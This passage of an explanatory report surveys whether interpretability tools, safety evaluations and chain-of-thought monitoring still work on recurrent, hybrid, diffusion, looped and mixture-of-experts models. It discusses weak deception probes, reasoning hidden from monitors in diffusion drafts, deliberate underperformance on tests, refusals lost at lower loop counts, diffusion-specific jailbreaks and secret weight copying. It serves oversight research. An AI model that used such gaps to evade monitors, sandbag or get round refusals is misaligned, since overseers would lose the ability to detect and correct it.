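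Anthropic's researchers checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against one. However, a plain statement that is consistently false would also survive translation. The descriptions contain many false details. For instance, the verbaliser named a historical source that a text about Korean royal history never mentioned. The researchers trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and they confirm important conclusions by other methods.

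### Features that change and probes that fail

Even on a single model, a method can give different results each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. On a much smaller model, the figure was 42%. Many of the unmatched features had sensible labels, so each autoencoder lacked concepts that the other had learned.

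Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This doesn't contradict the 30%, because they used a looser definition of a match and a small model. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding activations and predicting the next token, while the unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although each autoencoder divided that region into different features.

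This is less reassuring for safety than for science, because these tests count a feature as important if removing it greatly worsens the model's average performance on ordinary text. A concept that matters only when a model is planning something dangerous would rarely be active, so removing it would hardly change that average. If an inspector finds no feature for deception, the model may have no such concept, or the tool might have found one from a different random start.

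Probes are more repeatable, but they can fail on cases unlike their training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes, three of which had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training set. On other data, the best overall score was 0.722. Nearly all the probes did very well on one new test in which the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive, as they had in training. On role-playing scenarios, where the deception was in the answer itself, none scored above 0.706.

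A high AUROC can also hide a poor detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. At the 1% threshold, an agent service that handles 100,000 neutral turns a day would get 1,000 daily false alarms and still miss about four out of five cases.

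The agents in that test were Google's Gemini models, whose activations outsiders can't see, so the researchers gave the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations as it processed them. The results show how GLM represents Gemini's behaviour, not what happened inside Gemini.

### Could a standard require any of this?

No interpretability result is firm enough yet for a standard to make it a condition of release. A required test should give the same answer when two competent laboratories run it, and inspectors need to know how often it fails on models and situations that its designers did not use. Sparse autoencoders don't meet either condition. McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure an autoencoder's quality, so a standard couldn't define a good one. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary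 linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that the team has made basic research on such tools a lower priority.

Natural language autoencoders are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for deciding whether a model meets a safety standard. Anthropic's researchers say their measure of test awareness is suitable for comparing conditions, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. A pass mark on that scale would therefore mean little.

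Probes come closest to being usable in a safety standard. They take little enough compute to run continuously, and anyone with the weights and a set of labelled examples can measure their error rate. A standard could reasonably require a company that relies on a probe to report how many cases it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, using examples that the company did not choose. But the standard couldn't accept a result from one transformer as proof that a probe works on another. The recent deception probes scored at most 0.706 on a role-playing test, while an earlier probe of the same general type scored 0.964 on the same test with Llama 3.3 70B.

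## Do interpretability tools carry over to other architectures?

A linear probe needs only a vector of activations and some labelled examples, so in principle it should work on any neural network. But a tool that tracks which earlier tokens an attention head draws on is useless in a layer that has no attention. Researchers have tried both kinds of tool on recurrent, hybrid, diffusion and looped models. The better the tools work on these models, the less a move away from the transformer would set back interpretability research.

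### Recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several transformer interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of recurrent network without attention layers.

The researchers computed steering directions for seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in a similar transformer. Some behaviours barely changed in either model. They also tested the tuned lens, which adds a small fitted correction to the early readout at each layer. Its predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

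The researchers also ran a test closer to what a safety inspector would want. They fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes to find the correct answer on easy Alice prompts, then tested them on hard Bob prompts. The simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer, so it could often recover the right answer even though the model had been trained to give a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box", but they did not test methods that trace a computation from one component to the next.

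Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used one of those methods, along with sparse autoencoders. They compared a small Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The correlation averaged 0.74. It averaged 0.76 when they replaced Mamba with a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and 0.81 when they trained new autoencoders on the original Pythia model. By this measure, changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the random start. The closest matches were mostly simple features, though, such as one that responds to a single word. Complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

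The researchers also looked at how each model continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later says "Ms", a good model predicts "Okafor". In a transformer, one attention head records at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Ms". At the second "Ms", another head finds that record and copies "Okafor". Mamba has no attention heads. A step that mixes each token with the few before it combines "Ms" and "Okafor", and layer 17 stores the pair in its running state, one token late for unknown reasons. The algorithm is essentially the same, but the researchers had to start from scratch to find the components that carry it out.

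### Hybrid models

Sparse autoencoders work on hybrid models without much change if they read only the residual stream. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used one pipeline to train sparse autoencoders on seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Qwen3 models are transformers, while Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Sadeghi and Becker's probes also worked when converted between Qwen3.5 and two ordinary transformers.

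But a hybrid also keeps information in the running states of its recurrent layers, which tools for the residual stream don't examine directly. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and another hybrid, Falcon-H1, read a text. They then kept only the attention layers' cache or only the recurrent layers' states, and asked for an answer. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at exact recall with only the cache, and none with only the states. But they answered in the right language 70–80% of the time with only the states, compared with 1% with only the cache. The model's adopted persona also survived in the states. An inspector who examined only the attention layers could therefore miss the information that keeps a model in a particular persona.

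Researchers disagree about whether the recurrent layers can also look up facts. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in three hybrids. With only about 15% of its heads, one of them, Jamba, could still find a sentence hidden in a long text. With no heads, all three failed completely, and Michalak and Abreu concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

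In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found exceptions by swapping activations between runs instead of removing them. If a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a hybrid asked where the ball is has to work out "Alice" and then look up where she is. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and an attention layer did most of the lookup. But Nemotron-H also has recurrent layers after its last attention layer. When the researchers gave those layers the states from a story in which Alice is in the kitchen, the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" rose by a factor of 2.7, which was usually not enough to change the answer.

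Four of seven hybrids showed this effect. One of the four was a smaller model that Nvidia had made from a larger one, which did not show the effect, so an inspector couldn't predict it from the architecture alone. Both studies may be right about the models they tested. For example, the RecurrentGemma models that Michalak and Abreu used have a simpler kind of state that can't be searched in the same way.

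Kale and colleagues also found that, in all twelve hybrids and transformers they tested, a probe could still detect "Alice" after the main lookup, when later layers used that information less or not at all. A probe can therefore show that a model has some information without showing that the model is using it.

Researchers have had to redesign the sparse autoencoder to examine the running states themselves. In Gated DeltaNet, each token updates the state with a matrix that is the product of two vectors. An ordinary autoencoder's features are single vectors, so none of them can directly replace an update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces an autoencoder whose features have the same form as the updates. For a 128 × 128 state, this form also reduces the numbers needed for each feature from 16,384 to 256.

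Young replaced single updates with the best-matching autoencoder feature and compared the resulting predictions with those the model made when the update was deleted. Replacement preserved the original predictions better than deletion at 92.4% of the positions tested in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, and at 88.1% in a small Mamba-2 model. But deletion is a weak baseline, and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, replacement did no better than chance. Autoencoders trained from different random starts also shared fewer than 1% of their features. The method is promising for small models, but inspectors can't yet use it to determine what a large hybrid has stored.

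### Diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, diffusion models that start with blank positions and fill them in over several steps. To adapt the usual method, they had to choose whether to collect activations from blank or filled positions, and they had to steer the model again at every step.

With those changes, the autoencoders produced features that people could understand, and steering often worked better than in ordinary transformers. In the deepest layer tested, Dream's best steering score was 0.38, compared with −0.02 for a similar Qwen model. The score is higher when text expresses the chosen concept and remains fluent. The Qwen model did slightly better in one of the middle layers. Some of Dream's advantage may come from repeating the intervention over 30 steps.

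Google's DiffusionGemma raises a different problem. If the model could reason in the matrix of numbers that it passes between steps, overseers who read only the text would miss it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* tests this possibility. Each row of the matrix is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. If it gives "red" a probability of 70% and "blue" 30%, the row is

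0.7 × vector("red") + 0.3 × vector("blue")

A researcher can therefore translate a row back into a list of candidate tokens. The researchers removed the information about tokens with probabilities below 3%, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then checked the remaining candidates on 800 prompts from real users. Even at the first step, more than 85% were the token that finally appeared in that position, a token that appeared nearby, or one with a similar meaning to either. The longest stretch of hidden computation is about 1.1 times as long as that of Gemma 4, the original transformer, if overseers can read these candidates, and 28.6 times as long if they can't.

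The contents of each draft don't fully explain how the model got from one to the next. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to put its answer before its reasoning. By the fourth step its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the reasoning further down the page, then went back and changed the answer to 8. Someone who saw only the finished text might think the model knew the answer before doing any reasoning.

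In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 did not appear in the finished text.

Monitors that read the finished responses did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, DiffusionGemma's responses filled many blocks, which it writes in order, so the test provides little evidence about reasoning within a single block. The researchers also struggled to make the early readout work on the layers inside each step. They warn that their results may depend on how Google trained this model, and that more reinforcement learning could make the intermediate states harder to read.

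### Looped models

Looping adds hidden computation, but it may make some of that computation easier to read. In an ordinary transformer, applying the final readout to layer 10 gives only an approximation, because training never required that layer's output to work as a final answer. The looped model Huginn was trained with a varying number of passes, so its last two layers had to produce a sensible prediction whether the loop had run five times or thirty. A researcher can apply those two layers after any pass to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

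Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. Huginn first gave the options similar probabilities, then gave "fish" the highest, and then "echinoderm". When the wrong options were plausible, it switched away from a leading answer in 32% of cases. The earlier answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. Huginn took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

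Cui and Ye overstate the case when they call looped models of this kind "uniquely transparent". The readout shows which answer the model favours after each pass, but not why that answer changed, and a prediction for one token can't express an argument with several steps. The readout is also exact only at the end of a pass. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which also decoded Huginn's states, counts 2 + 4r + 2 states after r passes in a model with this design. With 30 passes that makes 124 states, and the last two layers learned to read only the 30 that end a pass.

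The advantage also depends on training with a variable number of passes. If Z.ai always trained GLM-5.4 with two passes, its later layers were never trained to use the state after only one pass. Even if they could use it, an inspector would gain only one extra reading per token.

### Do capable models represent the world alike?

One possible reason tools carry over is that capable models learn similar representations, whatever their architecture. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As image models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text.

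To measure similarity, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, researchers check whether both models place the same items close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "kitten", "dog" and "tiger" in one model, and "kitten", "tiger" and "lion" in the other. Two of the three match, so the overlap for "cat" is 2/3. In general, if A(x) and B(x) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of item x in the two models, the similarity is the average over all items of

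(number of items in both A(x) and B(x)) / k

Critics question both the measurements and the interpretation. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a more modest "Aristotelian" view. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they object that some of the apparent agreement may be due to chance, because larger models allow more accidental correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity rises with performance only under the nearest-neighbour measure. If models were converging on one representation, other reasonable measures should show the same trend.

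*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are similar but rejects the Platonic explanation, because reality is not a representation and so isn't something representations could converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that similarity can't settle what a representation is about. For example, two models might share a direction that responds to lies, but that direction might also respond to fiction, so an inspector would have to test for this in each model.

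The hypothesis therefore only weakly supports the assumption that a safety tool will work on a new architecture. Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba is more direct evidence of similar features, but both models were trained on the same text, which could explain much of the similarity whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### Which tools depend on attention?

| Tool | What it needs | What a new architecture changes |
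|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | Activation vectors and labelled examples | Little in recurrent models; diffusion models need steering at every step |
| Early readout | A residual stream | Little in recurrent models; unreliable inside DiffusionGemma's steps |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activation vectors from a lot of text | Little for a hybrid's residual stream; a redesign for its running states |
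| Tracing a computation | Knowledge of the model's components | Researchers have to find the components again |
| Analysis of attention heads | Attention layers | It covers only the layers that still have attention |

Only the last of these depends on attention itself. The others have carried over partly because Mamba, the hybrids, the diffusion models and Huginn all kept the residual stream. A design without one could be much harder to inspect, but these experiments don't test such a design.

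A new architecture would probably delay probes and residual-stream autoencoders by a few months. Researchers usually have to refit these tools for each new transformer anyway, so a change of architecture adds little work. The first paper on Mamba appeared in December 2023, and Paulo and colleagues published their tests four months later. Wang and colleagues' autoencoders followed six months after that.

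Tools for an architecture's new parts take longer to develop. Mamba-2 appeared in May 2024, and Young's autoencoder for running states came two years later and still failed on a model of moderate size. Huginn had been available for a year when Cui and Ye published their results. These delays are partly due to how few people were working on the problem, so more funding could shorten them. But a company could release and retire a model with a new kind of memory before anyone outside the company had a reliable way to inspect it. The delay was much shorter for DiffusionGemma because Google's own interpretability researchers studied it and published results soon after its release.

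## Do safety evaluations depend on the architecture?

Most safety evaluations are black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they don't need interpretability tools. A tester can find out whether a model will help with a crime without knowing whether it has attention layers. Black-box tests should work on any architecture that takes in text and returns text, and most of them do. But some newer architectures have settings that whoever runs the model can change after training, and a score at one setting may be wrong for another.

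### One task in a shared test harness

A test harness is software that runs evaluations and records the results. One open-source example is *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Inspect* comes with more than 200 evaluations, each with a dataset of problems, a solver that produces an answer, and a scorer that grades it.

The documentation includes a capture-the-flag task, a cybersecurity exercise in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a Linux computer. A run goes like this:

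1. Inspect starts an isolated virtual computer and copies the challenge's files onto it.
2. It sends the model its instructions and describes two tools, one for running shell commands and one for running Python programs.
3. The model writes a command, for example to list the files in a folder. Inspect runs the command and sends back the result as text.
4. This continues until the model submits a flag or the conversation reaches 30 messages. The model gets three attempts.
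5. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag.

A tester can switch models by changing about one word in the command that starts the run. DiffusionGemma would draft its command as a block and revise it, while GLM-5.4 would loop some of its layers before writing each token. Inspect would receive a finished command from either model, and the flag would be right or wrong.

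Researchers already run standard tests on unusual architectures. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tested their looped model Huginn with the same harness that other developers use for ordinary transformers. On a standard test of harmful requests, the 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning version of ByteDance's looped Ouro model gave the most harmful grade of answer 0.9% of the time, the same rate as an ordinary Qwen3 model.

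The tester still needs software that can run the model. Ouro can stop looping early when a token is easy, but popular programs for running models quickly require every token to pass through the same layers. This hampered attempts by Ouro's developers at reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). A tester with the same software might have to use a fixed number of loops, even if customers will use a version in which the number varies.

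Some evaluations also need more than a model's final answer. For instance, researchers can alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Ouro's developers couldn't alter the reasoning inside the model's loops, so they checked whether its answer changed from one loop to the next.

### Token and time budgets

An agent that can't solve a task might keep trying forever, so testers set a limit, usually in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much this limit affects the results. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the institute estimated the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. (More tokens don't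 always help. On a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.)

This problem affects ordinary transformers too, but other architectures make it worse, because testers can no longer use the number of tokens to judge how much computation the model has done. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that a looped model can run more loops without producing more text. The smaller Ouro model has 24 layers, so it performs 48 layer computations per token with two loops and 96 with four. A limit of 10 million tokens would therefore allow twice as much computation with four loops as with two. For a diffusion model, a block of 256 tokens uses the same share of a token budget whether the model refined it 12 times or 48 times.

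Time limits have a different drawback because they let faster models write more. DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens per second, so it could produce 5.4 million in an hour, while a model that writes 100 per second would produce 360,000. A limit on total computation would be fairer, but outsiders usually can't measure how much computation a company's private model uses.

### Testing with too few loops

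Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 40% on a test of some dangerous skill. A mathematics competition, AIME 2025, can stand in for that test. Ouro's developers trained it with up to four loops, and report these scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 0.3% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |

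If the company tests the model with two loops to save money, the model scores 25% and needs no extra safeguards. If customers then run the same weights with four loops, the model scores 46.3% on the same questions, so the company's test underestimated it by about 21 percentage points.

Testing only at the highest setting wouldn't solve the problem, because performance declines when the model runs more loops than it did in training. With eight loops, the model scores 38% and again falls below the threshold. The tester has to try several settings and use the best score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the ability of all advanced models as a function of computation instead of as a single number.

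The gap can be much larger in a model built to run with a variable number of loops. On school-level maths problems, Huginn scores zero with one loop and between 35% and 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strict the scoring is. A company that hosts its own model can fix the number of loops, but anyone who downloads Huginn can choose it.

### Refusing harmful requests with fewer loops

A model's score on a test of dangerous skills may be too low if the tester uses too few loops. When testing refusals, the greater risk is using more loops than customers will. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, sent 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests to Ouro models at each number of loops. When they cut the smaller reasoning model from four loops to two, it kept 89% of its accuracy on maths problems, but the share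 of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. A company that reduced the number of loops to save money and checked only the model's maths accuracy would miss the rise in harmful responses.

The effect was smaller in the larger reasoning model, where the rate of harmful help rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with two loops and to 34.4% with one. With fewer loops, both models could still recognise harmful requests but more often failed to refuse them. A probe on the smaller model's internal state separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.967 after one loop, compared with 0.986 after four.

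Ordinary transformers didn't behave this way when Azizi and colleagues removed some of their layers. A small Qwen3 model without two of its 28 layers kept 63% of its maths ability and 89% of its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. So less computation alone doesn't explain the safety problem.

Changing the safety training largely fixed the problem. Developers normally do this training at the full number of loops. When the researchers instead used a random number of loops for each example, Huginn helped with at most 4% of harmful requests at every setting from 1 to 32 loops, compared with 19.4% at four loops under standard training. Ouro's accuracy at the full number of loops didn't suffer, but with a single loop it still refused 58.5% of harmless requests, so that setting was safe but not very useful.

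More loops aren't always safer, either. Ouro's developers had found that harmful answers to plain requests became rarer as they added loops, even beyond the four used in training. But Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* that extra loops sometimes made deliberate attacks more successful. Their training method, designed for looped models, reduced the average success rate of attacks on the smaller Ouro model from 50% to 5%, while standard methods reduced it only to between 21% and 24%.

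### Refusals in diffusion models

Ordinary safety training seems to work on diffusion models, at least against plain requests. In *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues tested two diffusion models on a standard set of harmful requests, before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions and refuse such requests. The share of unsafe answers fell from 86% to 1.3% for LLaDA and from 66% to 1.9% for Dream, and the tests did not have to be changed to measure this.

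The results are much worse against attacks that exploit the way diffusion models write. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *A2D* that the trained version of Dream gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, but to 84.4% under an attack designed for diffusion models. Attacks developed for ordinary models succeeded 11% to 64% of the time. Further training with the usual refusal methods made no real difference to the diffusion-specific attack. Training the model to stop wherever harmful content appears in the text reduced that attack's success rate to zero, with little loss of general ability.

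A tester who used only plain requests would therefore have rated Dream almost perfectly safe. The same test can also make an ordinary transformer look safer than it is, since attacks work on those too. But testers have years of experience attacking ordinary transformers, and they need new attacks to find the weaknesses of a new architecture.

The number of refinement steps is another setting to check. In the diffusion model described in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), scores rose steeply up to four to eight steps and were nearly flat after 16 to 32. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) also found that accuracy rose with the number of steps, but a better-worded prompt with fewer steps could beat a worse one with more.

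There is less evidence about how the number of steps affects refusals in text models. Wang and colleagues found that the words of a refusal usually appear within the first 8% of steps, so a company that shortens or rearranges those steps could change whether the model refuses. *A Step in the Right Place* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing better step timings, warns that safety behaviour may change even when the weights stay the same.

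### Refusals in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models pose fewer problems for black-box tests. They generate text from left to right like other transformers, and testers have used the same evaluations on both for years. Differences appear when researchers try to find or change the parts of a model responsible for safety. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared which experts each model used for harmful and harmless requests. In OpenAI's open model and in OLMoE, the difference was concentrated in a few experts, but in Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer, it was spread out. A safety method that targets particular experts might work on one mixture-of-experts model and fail on another.

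Developers may be able to use the experts to make a model safer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can then remove. This reduced Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give about 25%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. RMU, an existing method that doesn't rely on removable experts, left Qwen3.5 with more hazardous knowledge (a score of 44.1%) but didn't reduce its general knowledge. On Gemma 4, RMU did better on both tests. The architecture made a new method possible, though not clearly a better one, and the same two tests could be used to evaluate both methods.

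### Is it the interface that makes evaluations reusable?

DiffusionGemma and IBM's Granite 4.1 produce text in very different ways, but both could attempt the capture-the-flag task. AlphaFold could not, even though it is a transformer, because it works on proteins instead of text. This suggests that a shared text interface lets testers reuse an evaluation, and that regulators would keep most of their tests if the industry abandoned the transformer.

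One objection is that a test can run on a new architecture but be less informative than before. Dream's 0.2% is an example. Scorers can also misjudge unusual failures. With only one loop, Ouro often wrote repetitive, on-topic nonsense, which an automatic judge could count as help with a harmful request. Azizi and colleagues had to filter out such answers, which left 98 of the smaller reasoning model's 260. In a test of long factual answers, Dream had a precision of 0.95, which normally means that nearly all of a model's claims are true, but *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) found that Dream had refused to answer or returned nothing for almost every question.

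Another objection is that the common interface partly depends on the common architecture. Much of the software that lets a tester swap one model for another was designed for models that generate one token at a time with a fixed amount of computation. Someone has to adapt it before testers can run the test on a very different model.

These objections show that a new architecture creates extra work, but testers can still reuse the questions, the virtual computers and most of the scorers. They have to add new attacks, check that the scorers still make sense, and repeat the tests at the settings that customers might use. Repeating 460 short requests at four loop counts takes little compute, but repeating agent tasks that use 50 million tokens each takes a lot. Testers will probably have to run the short tests at every setting and the long agent tasks only at the settings that look most dangerous.

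### Systems with no text interface

For systems that don't use text, a shared architecture helps testers very little. A weather model takes in atmospheric measurements and returns a forecast, so a tester needs records of past weather to compare it with. Daws (2026) reports in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* that the start-up TypeSafe has launched Jev, a model to automate decisions in software. If such a model returned only a decision, such as whether to approve a payment, a tester couldn't check whether it refuses harmful requests in words, and would need cases where the right decision is known. Inspect's division into a dataset, a solver and a scorer would still be useful, but testers would have to write new contents for all three.

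Image generators are an intermediate case, because many take in text but return pictures. Testers can reuse written requests, but they need a different scorer, such as a program that detects nudity. Test results can also depend on the generator's settings. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that image generators produced more unsafe pictures on almost every measure when they used fewer refinement steps.

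## What happens to the monitoring of reasoning when the architecture changes?

Interpretability tools and black-box tests mostly work on a new architecture after some adaptation. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is more fragile because it relies on a limitation of the ordinary transformer, which can do only so much computation before it has to write something down. A design without that limitation could give the same kinds of answers to the same questions while leaving much more of its reasoning unwritten.

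UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought matters most when actions are ambiguous. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its answers can't show whether it lacks the skills or is failing on purpose, but its chain of thought might.

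### Why a transformer has to write down long reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, information can move only up from one layer to the next at each position, or through attention from earlier positions to later ones. It can't move back down, so if the model works something out at layer 40, layer 10 can use the result only after the model has written a token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass.

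In the earlier example of the ball under five cups, a model might be able to follow 20 swaps in one pass. To follow 1,000, it would have to write down the ball's position about 50 times, and an overseer could read those notes.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several safety organisations, gives two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, which means that the model can't do a hard task without writing out intermediate steps. The second is propensity, which means that the model tends to write its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to. Necessity depends heavily on the architecture, while propensity comes from training and could disappear if training changed.

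Even when a model needs to write notes, an overseer may not be able to understand them. A model could give words private meanings, but models learn to write by imitating people, so by default they use words much as people do. The argument also applies only to harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, likely require it, but that not every dangerous action does.

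The paper lists several developments that could make chains of thought less useful. Much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, could make its reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could make it a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answers. The paper also warns about new architectures that reason internally, citing Huginn's design as an example.

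Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do three things:

- Develop standard evaluations of monitorability.
- Publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer that releases a model with a new architecture and no monitorable chain of thought should explain that decision in the system card.

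OpenAI published a set of such evaluations five months later, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

### Opaque serial depth

To compare architectures, we need a measure of how much a model can do between one readable step and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each has to wait for the result of the one before and nothing readable comes in between. Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain. Counting operations gives a more consistent comparison than counting layers, because designers divide networks into layers in different ways.

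For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then the two pairs of results, then the last two numbers. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Adding 8,192 numbers has a depth of 13, and adding a million has a depth of 20.

A network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Nobody can check every possible circuit, so researchers find one that works and report its depth as an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only about 2.6 times as high.

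Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version of the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the number of entries in each vector, and the half-brackets mean "round up". Each layer therefore counts for the equivalent of four sums across a vector, one sum across the text and 17 other steps. A model with 64 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 2²⁰ tokens (about a million) has a depth of

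64 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 64 × 89 = 5,696

Doubling the length of the text would add only 64 to the model's depth of 5,696, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth. If the model ran all its layers four times before writing each token, its depth would be 4 × 5,696 = 22,784.

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if any closed model had more than twice that. Looping an ordinary 64-layer model four times would raise its depth to about a third above the 17,000 maximum for open models, without adding any weights. GLM-5.4's looping adds only about 36% to its depth.

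Depth limits how long a chain of unwritten steps can be, but it doesn't measure ability, because a model also has to learn to use that depth. By the same formula, Huginn has a depth of about 21,000 when it runs 64 passes on a text of 4,096 tokens, yet it is a small research model that struggles with school mathematics.

The two groups' figures aren't interchangeable, either. Redwood's formula gives roughly 2,000 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated, partly because Redwood allows a single step to do more. Anyone who set a limit on depth would have to specify which group's method to use.

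### What counts as readable?

Most of the disagreement is about which intermediate steps an overseer can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a step is readable. One is to test whether someone who sees only that step can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask how the model learned to produce the step. If training rewarded the model for imitating human text there, the step is probably readable.

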